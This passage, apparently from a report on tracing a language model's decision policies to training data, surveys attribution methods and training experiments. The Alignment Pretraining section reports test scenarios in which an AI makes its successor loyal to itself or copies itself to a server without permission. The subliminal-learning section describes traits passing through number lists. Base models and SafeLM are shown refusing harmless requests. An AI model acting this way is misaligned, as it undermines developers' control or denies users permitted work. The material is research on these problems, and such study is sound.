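The low scores for facts have at least two causes. Among the top ten sentences that K-FAC found for the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent mentioned only one of the two names in the fact and 19 per cent mentioned both. One cause is that a model can evidently get many facts right from other clues, such as how common a possible answer is. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that named both, along with many that named only a rarer one, the share of facts the model knew fell only from 20.5 to 17.3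 per cent. Another cause is a flaw in the scoring, which scales all gradients to the same length and so favours fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", in which one name makes up much of the text.

Dai and colleagues give a further reason not to treat every unexpected document as a mistake. They studied 15 grammatical patterns in five small models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contain it, removed the 60,000 remaining sentences with the highest influence scores (about 2.5 per cent of the corpus), and retrained. Accuracy on the pattern fell further than when they removed random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss occurred for all 15 patterns in all five models and ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less.

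The 60,000 sentences were also specific to their pattern, since removing those selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. So a model can learn a pattern from documents that don't contain it. By analogy, a model may learn how a court weighs delay partly from texts that never mention the court, and an evaluation that counts only court judgments as correct would treat those texts as errors.

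### When the model has learned a rule well

The 2026 experiment that comes closest to tracing a decision policy uses invented sorting rules. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on documents about these rules. One rule sends vehicles to a queue called Birch or Cedar depending on whether they have stalled. Because the rules were made up, the model could have learned them only from these documents. The test questions described new objects in different words. For a rule covered by N documents, an attribution method's score was the share of those documents that it ranked in its top N.

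No gradient method in its usual form found more than 32 per cent of the documents. In a simpler task, where each invented function always returns the same value, having more documents for each function made them harder to find. As the number rose from 1 to 50, the success rate fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent for TRAK, another gradient method, and from 70 to 45 per cent for EK-FAC.

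Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the usual penalty, −log p. Its gradient for a token equals (1 − p) times the gradient of a different penalty, −log[p/(1 − p)]. If the model assigns the word "Cedar" a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − p is 0.01. If it assigns the name of an irrelevant object a probability of 0.2, the factor is 0.8, or 80 times as large. The words that state the outcome of a well-learned rule therefore contribute almost nothing to the document's score, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further.

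Switching to the second penalty moved one document about a sorting rule from rank 1,499 out of 1,500 to rank 12. When Yu and colleagues also scored each document using only its ten highest-scoring tokens, the average success rate rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The sorting rules remained harder than the functions. The new penalty also helped on an existing set of factual questions. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retraining had lowered accuracy by 30 per cent, and the drop was 46 per cent when the ranking used both changes.

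BM25 did well throughout because each invented rule had its own vocabulary, and searching for the words in the question led to the right documents. This is unlikely to work as well for courts, because words like "delay" and "detention" occur in judgments, textbooks and angry columns alike.

### Different methods, different documents

Relying on only one method can easily mislead a tester. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods on 35 models, made by fine-tuning each of seven base models on each of five datasets. The methods fall into four families: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, and text search. The researchers left out retraining because it would have taken too much compute.

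Rankings from different families had little in common. Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only within a family. Across families, it exceeded 65 per cent only between text search and embeddings. These patterns barely changed between models. BM25 often matched documents because they shared standard instructions, while gradients and embeddings tended to group examples with a similar structure or kind of response.

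The comparison shows how much the methods disagree, but not which is right. It also shows how easily someone could run several methods and report only the one that traces the behaviour to their preferred source, a danger Schoenegger and Roth note themselves. Retraining can settle such disagreements. For example, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) retrained models without the documents that each of four methods had selected. Removing the documents chosen by the paper's own method did more damage than removing those chosen by BM25 or TrackStar, but an independent test would be more convincing.

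### Scoring documents against a trait

An influence function starts from a particular answer, and its scores can reflect that answer's incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that had learned to give malicious advice. Asked about revenge, the model recommended an illegal weapon and mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws in passing. Ordinary influence scores pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

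Concept Influence replaces the answer in the formula with a trait:

I(z, v) = ∇f(v)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here v is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the trait, and f(v) measures how far the model's activity on a test question points in that direction. Researchers can find v by training a probe. A high score now means that the document strengthened the trait. For the revenge question, the top-scoring themes included criminality and conspiracy theories.

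Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmless and half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, wrong mathematics or objectionable opinions. They removed the highest-scoring examples, fine-tuned the model again, and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. Removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced the trait more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples, about the same as the 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. A simpler method, which measures only how far the model's activations on a document point in the direction of the trait, took 57 seconds. It did well when the training examples resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely when they did not, as with the mathematics.

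The results were less clear on a real collection of conversations with an assistant. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The simple method gave the best compromise. It selected a twentieth of the data and produced a model that scored 67 for following instructions and 0.8 for "evil". Concept Influence was slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the selection was very small and better when it exceeded a tenth of the data. These differences are hard to interpret because there was so little of the trait to remove.

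To trace a decision policy to training documents, a tester has to measure how each document affected the model's decisions, not only how much it strengthened an internal direction that corresponds to long delay. Laubrock's probes showed that a model can represent a feature internally and still use it wrongly or not at all. If the tester measured only the direction, a document that taught the model to recognise long delays would score high even if the model ignores delay when it decides.

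### Why a decision policy is hard to trace

Thousands of documents may teach the same policy. If a model is trained on 10,000 judgments that weigh delay in the same way, removing one should change its cue weights very little, probably by less than the chance difference between two training runs. An exact estimate of that change would not help the tester much, because the tester wants to know the combined effect of all the judgments.

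Adding up the effects of removing documents individually does not give the effect of removing them together. Imagine that either of two textbooks is enough to teach a model a rule. Removing just one has no effect, so the individual effects add up to zero, but if both are removed, the model no longer learns the rule. Even the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 behaves this way. Dropping the 3 raises it by 0.33 and dropping the 10 lowers it by 2, which adds up to −1.67, but dropping both lowers it by 2.5.

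*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the problem. The standard formula for a group adds up the scores of its members. The paper adds a term for every pair of documents, which is large when the two affect the target in similar ways. Suppose a model has learned a policy so well that its penalty on the right answer is at its minimum, and that the penalty grows as ½d² when a parameter moves a distance d away. The slope at the minimum is zero, so the standard formula gives every document a score of zero. If removing either of two documents moves the parameter by 1, removing one raises the penalty by 0.5, but removing both raises it by 2. Including the pair terms gives the correct increase of 2.

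On six combinations of small models and datasets, the corrected scores predicted the effects of retraining without a group much better than the standard scores did. Heo and colleagues applied the method to a language model only to select fine-tuning examples, and it did best on five of seven tasks. The method also cannot predict a sudden change far from the current parameters. Gu and colleagues found such changes when a fact became frequent enough for a model to store. If policies behave similarly, removing a third of a court's judgments might have no effect, while removing half could erase what the model had learned.

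A behaviour that is widespread in the training data can be hard to remove by deleting documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the tenth of the training documents with the highest influence on toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half reduced it by 33 per cent but also made the model 21 per cent worse on a standard measure of text prediction. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of ordinary function words and single odd words in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead trained the model with a penalty on the small clusters of words with the highest scores, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. A court's way of weighing facts may likewise appear in only a few sentences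 of each judgment, in which case deleting whole documents would remove a lot of unrelated text.

### A procedure that could support a claim

A tester with access to the training data can begin by collecting candidate documents with both text search, such as BM25, and a gradient method, such as K-FAC. The tester should keep documents that either method ranks high, because their rankings overlap so little that requiring both would discard most of what each can find. Text search is fast enough to cover a whole corpus, whereas gradient methods usually have to work on a sample.

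The next step is to rank the candidates by a contrast between two answers to the same case, one that follows the court's policy and one that follows the common view:

ΔI(z) = I(z, court's answer) − I(z, popular answer)

The facts and wording of the case are the same in both, so their effects should largely cancel. The comparison requires cases on which the court and the public disagree, including some where only the court finds a violation and some where only the public does. A newspaper column that pushes the model towards "violation" whatever the facts might score +2 in a case of the first kind and −2 in one of the second, which averages to zero. A practice guide that explains when the court excuses a delay should have a positive score in both.

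These contrasts can only suggest which documents matter, so the tester then has to retrain the model without those documents. The experiment by Dai and colleagues is a good example to follow. They scored sentences on one set of test pairs and measured the damage from removing them on another. Each retrained model had the same starting parameters and data order as the original, and they repeated the comparison with five different starting points. Five is the minimum for their statistical test to reach the usual 5 per cent level, because the probability of removal doing more damage in every pair of runs by chance is 1 in 32 with five pairs and 1 in 16 with four.

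The measure of success should be the retrained model's cue weights and its rate of yes answers, because its accuracy could fall for many other reasons. Its weights for a different court should stay roughly the same. To deal with overlapping sources, the tester can remove them separately and together. An invented set of results shows why:

| Documents removed | Cosine with the court's weights |
|---|---|
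| None | 0.80 |
| Random legal texts, same amount as judgments and textbooks together | 0.79 |
| Judgments | 0.77 |
| Textbooks and commentary | 0.76 |
| Judgments, textbooks and commentary | 0.45 |

The last row shows that the model needed at least one of the two sources, but either was enough. Someone who removed only the judgments would therefore conclude that they hardly mattered. If the cosine had stayed near 0.8 in every row, the policy would probably have come from documents that neither search found, or from common opinion.

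Even if removing the judgments changes the model's behaviour, this doesn't show what the model learned from them. Matlin and colleagues warn that an intervention can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The judgments might have supplied legal vocabulary that the model needs to understand the questions. To check this, the tester could keep the judgments in the corpus but shuffle their outcomes, which preserves the vocabulary but breaks the link between facts and decisions. If the model then no longer weighs the facts as the court does, it must have learned to do so from that link.

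Full retraining is affordable only for small models, and a small model may never learn a policy that a large one picks up from the same text. For a large open model such as Olmo 3, the tester could repeat a late stage of training without the candidate documents, but this would miss anything the model had already learned in pretraining. If a company keeps its corpus secret, outsiders can't even take the first step, which is to search it.

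## Experiments that train models on chosen texts

Researchers can choose the training texts themselves instead of searching a corpus for the texts behind a behaviour. They train one model with the chosen texts and another without them, keep everything else the same, and compare the two. Any difference between the models must come from the texts or from chance, whereas a count shows only that a model and its corpus agree.

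In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tested whether the word "Okay" helps a model solve maths problems because of its place in the training data. The base version of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters solved 42 per cent of a set of problems, and 78 per cent when the researchers made its answers begin with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". The word opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning texts in the model's midtraining data. That count doesn't prove that the word's place in those texts causes the improvement, so the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a midtraining mixture of 10 billion tokens. They trained copies of the same saved model on the original and edited mixtures, with the same settings, data order and random seed. When answers began with "Chicken", the model trained on the edited mixture solved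 37.2 per cent of the problems, compared with 2.4 per cent for the one trained on the original.

"Okay" still worked, at 38.3 per cent, after the edit removed the word from the midtraining data. It had already improved accuracy before midtraining, so the model had probably learned the association earlier. The edit shows that midtraining text can create such an association, but not that the original one came from midtraining. Experiments with a court's judgments have the same limit. They could show that adding judgments teaches a model the court's policy, but an existing model may still have learned that policy from textbooks.

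The comparison also needs controls. A model trained on extra judgments has seen more legal text than one trained without them, so the second model should get an equal amount of text on the same topic with different content. Both models also need the same post-training, because post-training can strengthen or reverse the effects of pretraining. Even with these controls, small differences should be treated with caution. In a further edit, Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose". Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6 to 17 per cent, but accuracy with "Think step by step" also rose, from 12 to 15 per cent, even though the edit had removed that phrase.

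### Attitudes and cue weights

Training can make a model readier to say yes without changing how it weighs the facts. In the formula for a decision policy, this is a change in the constant. Suppose a model's weighted sum is −1 for a short delay and +1 for a long one. The logistic formula turns these sums into the following probabilities of finding a violation:

| | Short delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|
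| Before training | 27% | 73% |
| Constant rises by 1 | 50% | 88% |
| Weight of a long delay rises by 1 | 27% | 88% |

Cases with long delays show the same rise from 73 to 88 per cent in the second and third rows, so a tester also needs cases with short delays to tell the two apart. In the second row, the model has acquired an attitude, since it finds more violations whatever the facts. In the third, it has changed how it weighs cases.

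In an institution's recorded outcomes, both the facts and the results vary from case to case, so a model trained on them has a direct chance to learn how much weight the institution gives each fact. Most of the experiments below train models on other kinds of text and test them with questions where one side is always the desired answer.

### Text about how AI systems behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One version had the ordinary data, and for another they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The other two had the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents in which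 AI systems face a difficult choice. In one version's documents the AI systems act as their developers would want ("aligned"), and in the other's they act against their developers' wishes ("misaligned").

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one of them, an AI system designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. For 2,671 of the questions, other language models had written the synthetic documents, about 2,800 of each kind per question, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The remaining 1,503 questions had no documents of their own. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

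| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last two rows make the best comparison because the added documents are equal in amount and describe the same situations, but the AI system chooses differently in them. The rates differ by 42 points on the first set of questions and 34 on the second. Comparing the last row with the first would not rule out that any extra text about AI systems in difficult situations lowers the rate. The filtered version is harder to interpret because its blocklist removed neutral discussion of AI along with stories about evil machines, and repeats of other documents replaced what was removed.

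Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, since a single run took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. Their error bars cover differences in how the questions were phrased, but not differences between training runs. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent could therefore be due to chance, particularly since the second set of questions shows no rise. The fall to 9 and 6 per cent is much less likely to be due to chance.

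All four versions then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Given a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time and the ordinary version 34 per cent, so most of the gap between them survived. The version with misaligned documents had done worse than the ordinary one before post-training, but now did better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. One run per version can't confirm that, but the reversal shows that it is risky to infer a finished model's behaviour from its base model.

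Adding the aligned documents late in training also worked. In one comparison of finished models, the rate of misaligned choices was 13.2 per cent when the documents appeared throughout training and 15.2 per cent when they appeared only in a final billion tokens of continued pretraining, half of them synthetic. The later approach used less than a tenth as much synthetic text. An organisation could therefore influence an existing model without paying to train a new one. Researchers have also used continued pretraining with scripted Chinese news.

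The model is unlikely to have answered the second set of questions by simply memorising the documents, but its answers do not show that it learned to weigh anything. A model that had learned only that AI assistants choose the cooperative option would get every question right. The documents explain why the AI system rejected the alternative, so a model could have learned reasons from them, but the questions do not measure this. A better test would keep the action the same and change one fact. For example, an AI system might copy itself to another server with its operators' permission in one case and without it in another. Until someone runs such a test, the result is strong evidence that pretraining text can change an attitude but provides little evidence about cue weights.

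### First-person reactions to everyday events

Institutions also produce text that never states their views, such as letters in which officials react to individual applicants. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, studied whether reactions alone can pass on the belief behind them. They relied on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a single belief about oneself shapes how a person reacts to events, what they notice, and how they explain what happened.

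Wu and colleagues fine-tuned ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 short replies to everyday events such as a late bus. They trained six versions of each model, one for each of the beliefs that one is worthless, worthy, unlovable, lovable, incapable or capable. The events and questions were the same for all six versions, and at most 1.2 per cent of the replies contained words that name a belief. The models then took a questionnaire that clinicians had written, with six replies to each situation, one per belief. The researchers counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. On kinds of questions absent from the training data, such as why something had happened, the share of choices that matched the trained belief rose from 16.7 per cent to between 31 and 41 per cent.

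As a control, Wu and colleagues trained three of the models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. The models chose the "worthy" replies 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before this training. Training on replies based on the belief of being worthy added another 5 to 17 points. Without the control, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the belief.

Although the fine-tuning had cast the model as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor, the shift was still 44 to 88 per cent as large with no system prompt, or with one that called the model a helpful assistant. The shift also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on replies written from the belief of being incapable chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, on factual questions that both could answer. The two knew about as much, since they got almost the same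 number of questions right when "I don't know" was not an option. The "worthless" versions were 7 to 15 points less likely than the "worthy" ones to state a need of their own. Wu and colleagues had predicted both effects before the test, but other predictions did less well, and the "unlovable" and "lovable" versions showed no clear difference in behaviour.

The "I don't know" result resembles a change of threshold, since the models had the same knowledge but a higher bar for answering. Wu and colleagues also checked how much the choices depended on the situation. For one model, they subtracted the score each reply received after a neutral opening that described no particular event. The shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over the others. The model had mostly become more likely to give certain replies whatever had happened, which is an attitude rather than a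 way of weighing cases. If letters from a suspicious welfare office had a similar effect, the model would probably set a higher bar for every applicant, without necessarily learning which facts made the office suspicious.

### Which features of a text change a model's stance

In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) asked how the style of a text affects what a model learns from it. They used 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals. The passages in each pair share a topic and differ in one of ten features, such as moral vocabulary or hedging. For example, one passage mentions a "moral duty" to free animals trapped in ventilation shafts, and its counterpart mentions a "protocol". For each feature, the researchers fine-tuned a base model on the 100 passages with the feature and, separately, on the 100 without it. They did this with five random seeds and two models.

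An earlier version of the experiment had failed in an instructive way. Brazilek and Dunn had measured how well the fine-tuned models predicted text about animal welfare, and moral vocabulary seemed to have a strong effect. The effect nearly vanished when the two passages in each pair shared most of their words about animals. The models had learned vocabulary, not a stance. The final test therefore uses 50 questions with two prepared answers, one in favour of the animals and one that acknowledges the concern but concludes otherwise. The two answers share nearly all their words about animal welfare. The score is the difference between their average log-probabilities per token, and the table shows how much higher it was after training on passages with the feature:

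| Feature | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluation | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Present rather than distant past | +0.069 | +0.069 |
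| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a text passes on a position if it asserts one, but not if it only describes a scene. Their results fit this rule loosely. Their narrative example, in which a crew member opens a panel and frees an animal, asserts no position, yet narrative raised the score in both models. Certainty and hedging are nearly opposites, but Mistral's score changed clearly with one and hardly at all with the other. With 100 passages per feature, the ranking of the features is probably unreliable. The null result for the first person agrees with the findings of Wu and colleagues, who attribute the spread of a belief to the model producing the reactions as its own replies, not to the word "I".

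Before any training, both base models favoured the animals in 48 of the 50 questions. Llama's score fell from 0.774 to 0.656 after training on passages with emotion words, and to 0.485 after training on passages without them. The emotional style therefore weakened Llama's existing stance less than the neutral style did. Only moral vocabulary, evaluation and severe harm raised Llama's score above its starting point when present.

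The experiment's questions did not vary the number of animals, the pain or the benefit to people, so it measures a model's attitude but not how that attitude depends on these factors. Its results suggest that a newspaper column calling slow trials a disgrace would change a model's attitude more than a court's plain list of cases would, although the model could learn how outcomes depend on the facts only from the list.

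### Grok and OpenAI's policy

In December 2023, Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy. An xAI engineer said this happened because some ChatGPT outputs from the web had got into Grok's training data. If so, Grok had learned at least a sentence from ChatGPT, but not necessarily OpenAI's rule about which requests to refuse.

Wang and colleagues' experiments show how the opening words of an answer can lead to a refusal without any rule. When they made the Olmo 3 base model begin its answer with "I'm sorry", it tended to refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. When they made it begin with "Okay,", it refused less and gave more harmful answers. A model trained on many ChatGPT refusals may sometimes produce an opening like "I'm sorry", and the rest of the refusal is then the most probable continuation.

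A model that follows a rule about refusals should refuse some requests and accept others. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) tested three early base models and found that they refused 48 per cent of harmful requests and 3 per cent of harmless ones. The post-trained versions refused 90 per cent of the harmful requests and 3 per cent of the harmless ones. Post-training therefore made the models refuse harmful requests more often, but the base models already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

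One of the three, LLaMA 1, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, while its finished version gave long moral explanations. Models can evidently learn to refuse harmful requests without ChatGPT's text, though that text may well have supplied the familiar phrasing in later models.

The evidence for a rule is weaker than these percentages suggest. Kissane and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Some of LLaMA 1's refusals were claims that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. One explanation offered in the discussion below the post is that people online very often write that they can't help because they don't know how. The role in the prompt matters too. One commenter reports that Pythia, another model trained on text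 from before ChatGPT, refused 13 per cent of harmful requests in a plain dialogue and all of them after an introduction that described a helpful and polite assistant.

Kissane and colleagues also computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average internal activity on harmless requests from its average internal activity on harmful ones. Removing this direction nearly eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, as it does in finished models. Post-training had apparently strengthened something these two base models already contained. The method failed on the LLaMA 1 base model, where refusals may work differently.

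Developers have since begun to put refusals into pretraining data deliberately. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset that turns harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text, and reports that attacks on the base model succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.9 per cent without the reflections. It also describes failures of SafeLM, an earlier model with safety training in its pretraining stage, which refused to design an advertisement for nappies because it would not help with anything about children's products. SafeLM responded to a fact in the request but gave the mention of children far too much weight. This comes closer to a change in cue weights than anything in the experiments on attitudes, although it is only one anecdote.

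Nearly every developer wants its models to refuse obviously harmful requests, so none of this shows that a model has inherited OpenAI's policy in particular. To find out whose rule Grok was applying, a tester would have needed requests that ChatGPT refused and other companies' models accepted.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described how a model can pass on a trait through text that does not mention it, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published a later version of their paper in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. They gave a "teacher" model a system prompt that said it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators,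 and fine-tuned a "student" model, which never saw the teacher's system prompt, on 10,000 of the rest. They then asked the student for its favourite animal. In the most successful of the settings that used the model's default system prompt, the share of answers that named a wolf rose from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and the student having the same starting parameters. A model with two parameters, a and b, both starting at zero, illustrates this. Its answer about numbers is a + b, and its answer about animals is b. Training the teacher to like wolves raises b to 1, which also raises its answer about numbers to 1. A student with the same starting point is then trained to imitate the teacher's answer about numbers. Gradient descent raises a and b to 0.5 each, so the student's answer about animals also rises to 0.5. If the student's answer about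 numbers were a − b instead, the same training would move a to 0.5 and b to −0.5, and its answer about animals would fall to −0.5. In a real model, the starting parameters determine which of these connections exist, so two models that started differently may not share them.

The general argument is short. Let Δ be the teacher's small change in parameters, and let A be a table of how strongly each parameter affects the outputs that the student imitates. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by AΔ. A small imitation step of size η moves the student's parameters by ηAᵀAΔ, and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

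Δᵀ(ηAᵀAΔ) = η‖AΔ‖²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) states the theorem in terms of penalties: if the student and teacher start from the same parameters, a small enough imitation step on any data, even meaningless data, cannot make the student do worse on the penalty used to train the teacher. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) trained a small network to imitate a teacher's outputs on random noise. The network gained the teacher's ability to recognise handwritten digits, provided the two had started from the same parameters.

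Newer experiments show that a shared starting point helps a great deal but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared small Pythia models that differed in their random starting parameters, the order of their pretraining data, or both. They counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any of the control students, which were trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

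| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The strongest transfers between different models often required so much training that the student became worse at ordinary language. Simple number frequencies carried part of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher began its answers with each number. These still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in the Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in a second family, OLMo.

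A shared start mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. The signal was also less hidden, because the probabilities covered animal names even when the text contained none. When the researchers removed the names from the calculation in some of these experiments, the transfer fell sharply.

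The effect is fragile in other ways. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned the student with its default system prompt, and when they left that prompt out of the test, the share of wolf answers was only about 13 per cent instead of 50. They also found no effect when they trained all of the student's parameters. Their successful runs had used LoRA, a method that needs less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Tang and colleagues did get a transfer by training all the parameters of a small model, so the effect can occur without LoRA. Whether it does may depend on the model and the training settings.

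The Grok case probably had little to do with subliminal learning. ChatGPT and Grok came from different companies and presumably from different starting parameters, and the text that passed between them was a readable sentence. Subliminal learning is a greater danger when a company trains a new model on the outputs of another version of the same model.

A favourite animal is a very simple attitude, and even simple attitudes are not always passed on exactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, in a test with 30 colours, students often picked up related traits as well. The theorem applies to any trait that a teacher acquires by a small step of training, including a court's decision policy, but it guarantees only that the student's penalty will not rise. A student that finds violations more often, without weighing delay as the court does, could meet that condition.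 To test whether the policy itself is passed on, researchers could fine-tune a teacher on a court's rulings, train a student on the teacher's lists of numbers, and give the student cases that differ in one fact at a time.

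## Training models on an institution's past decisions

The most direct way to give a model an institution's way of deciding is to train it on the institution's past decisions. People built systems this way long before language models existed, and a London medical school provides a clear example of what can go wrong.

### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s, Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School, wrote a computer program to help choose which applicants to interview. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) describe the case in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. Franglen analysed how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results correlated 90 to 95 per cent with the selection panel's grades. The program was meant to save work and make selection more consistent. By 1982 it did all the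 initial selection.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and people from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of its about 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or origin. The Commission decided not to serve a formal notice on the school, which later offered places to three people it had rejected.

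The high correlation between the program's scores and the panel's does not prove Lowry and Macpherson's claim that the program only reflected an existing bias. Suppose a panel treats applicants with foreign names, a tenth of the total, like everyone else, and a program copies the panel's grades exactly but lowers those applicants' grades by half a standard deviation. The program's scores still correlate with the panel's at 0.99, although the bias is entirely new. Franglen's method is better evidence for the claim, since he based the program on the staff's own choices. A comparison of cue weights would have answered the question by showing how much a surname affected the panel's grades and how much it affected the program's.

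St George's still admitted more minority students than most London medical schools. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at the Westminster Medical School. This worried Lowry and Macpherson, who asked what other schools were doing. Anyone who looked inside the St George's program could have found the penalty. The Commission criticised the staff because many did not know what the program contained, and those who did had failed to report it.

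Amazon's abandoned hiring tool raised the same problem three decades later. Lumley (2018) wrote a question-and-answer blog post that seems to be about Amazon until a late answer names St George's. He points out that a model that estimates each applicant's chance of acceptance should not be affected by the overall proportions in the data, but will be affected by human bias in the past decisions. The organisation should therefore have audited the results.

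### Eight social sciences and four tiers of journals

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) used academic publishing as the record of past decisions. They studied whether a model can learn which research ideas a field values from where the field published earlier ones.

In each of eight social sciences, experts sorted journals into four tiers, called exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model condensed each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, authors and journal name. Gong and colleagues then fine-tuned three models per field on between 2,094 and 5,593 pitches, each paired with one word, its journal's tier. All the test articles appeared after 30 June 2025, so the fine-tuned models are unlikely to have memorised which journal published them. The test articles were split evenly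 among the four tiers, so random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

All 24 fine-tuned models beat the versions they started from, by 35 percentage points on average. The table compares the best fine-tuned model in each field with the best model without that training.

| Field | Best fine-tuned model | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Economics | 69.5% | 44.5% |
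| Communication | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| Sociology | 65.5% | 31.9% |
| Management | 59.2% | 38.8% |
| Political science | 58.5% | 35.0% |
| Business and finance | 55.5% | 33.5% |
| Public administration | 55.0% | 30.0% |

In management, the researchers also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members as expert judges. Each expert rated eight pitches, which gave about three ratings per pitch. Their majority vote was right for 41.6 per cent of the 89 pitches that did not end in a tie. A panel of 174 junior researchers, with about 21 ratings per pitch, reached 40.8 per cent. Eleven leading models from March 2026 averaged 31.1 per cent. A pair of fine-tuned models reached 62.9 per cent on the same 89 pitches as the experts, so excluding ties does not explain the experts' low score.

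The experts, however, had a different task from the fine-tuned models, because they rated the quality of an idea by written criteria without first seeing thousands of pitches labelled with the right tier. The leading models had no labelled examples either, and they seem to have failed mostly by drawing the lines between tiers in the wrong places. Six of the eleven never assigned the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of the articles in a single tier. Even a model that ranked all the articles perfectly would score only 25 per cent if it labelled them all "strong".

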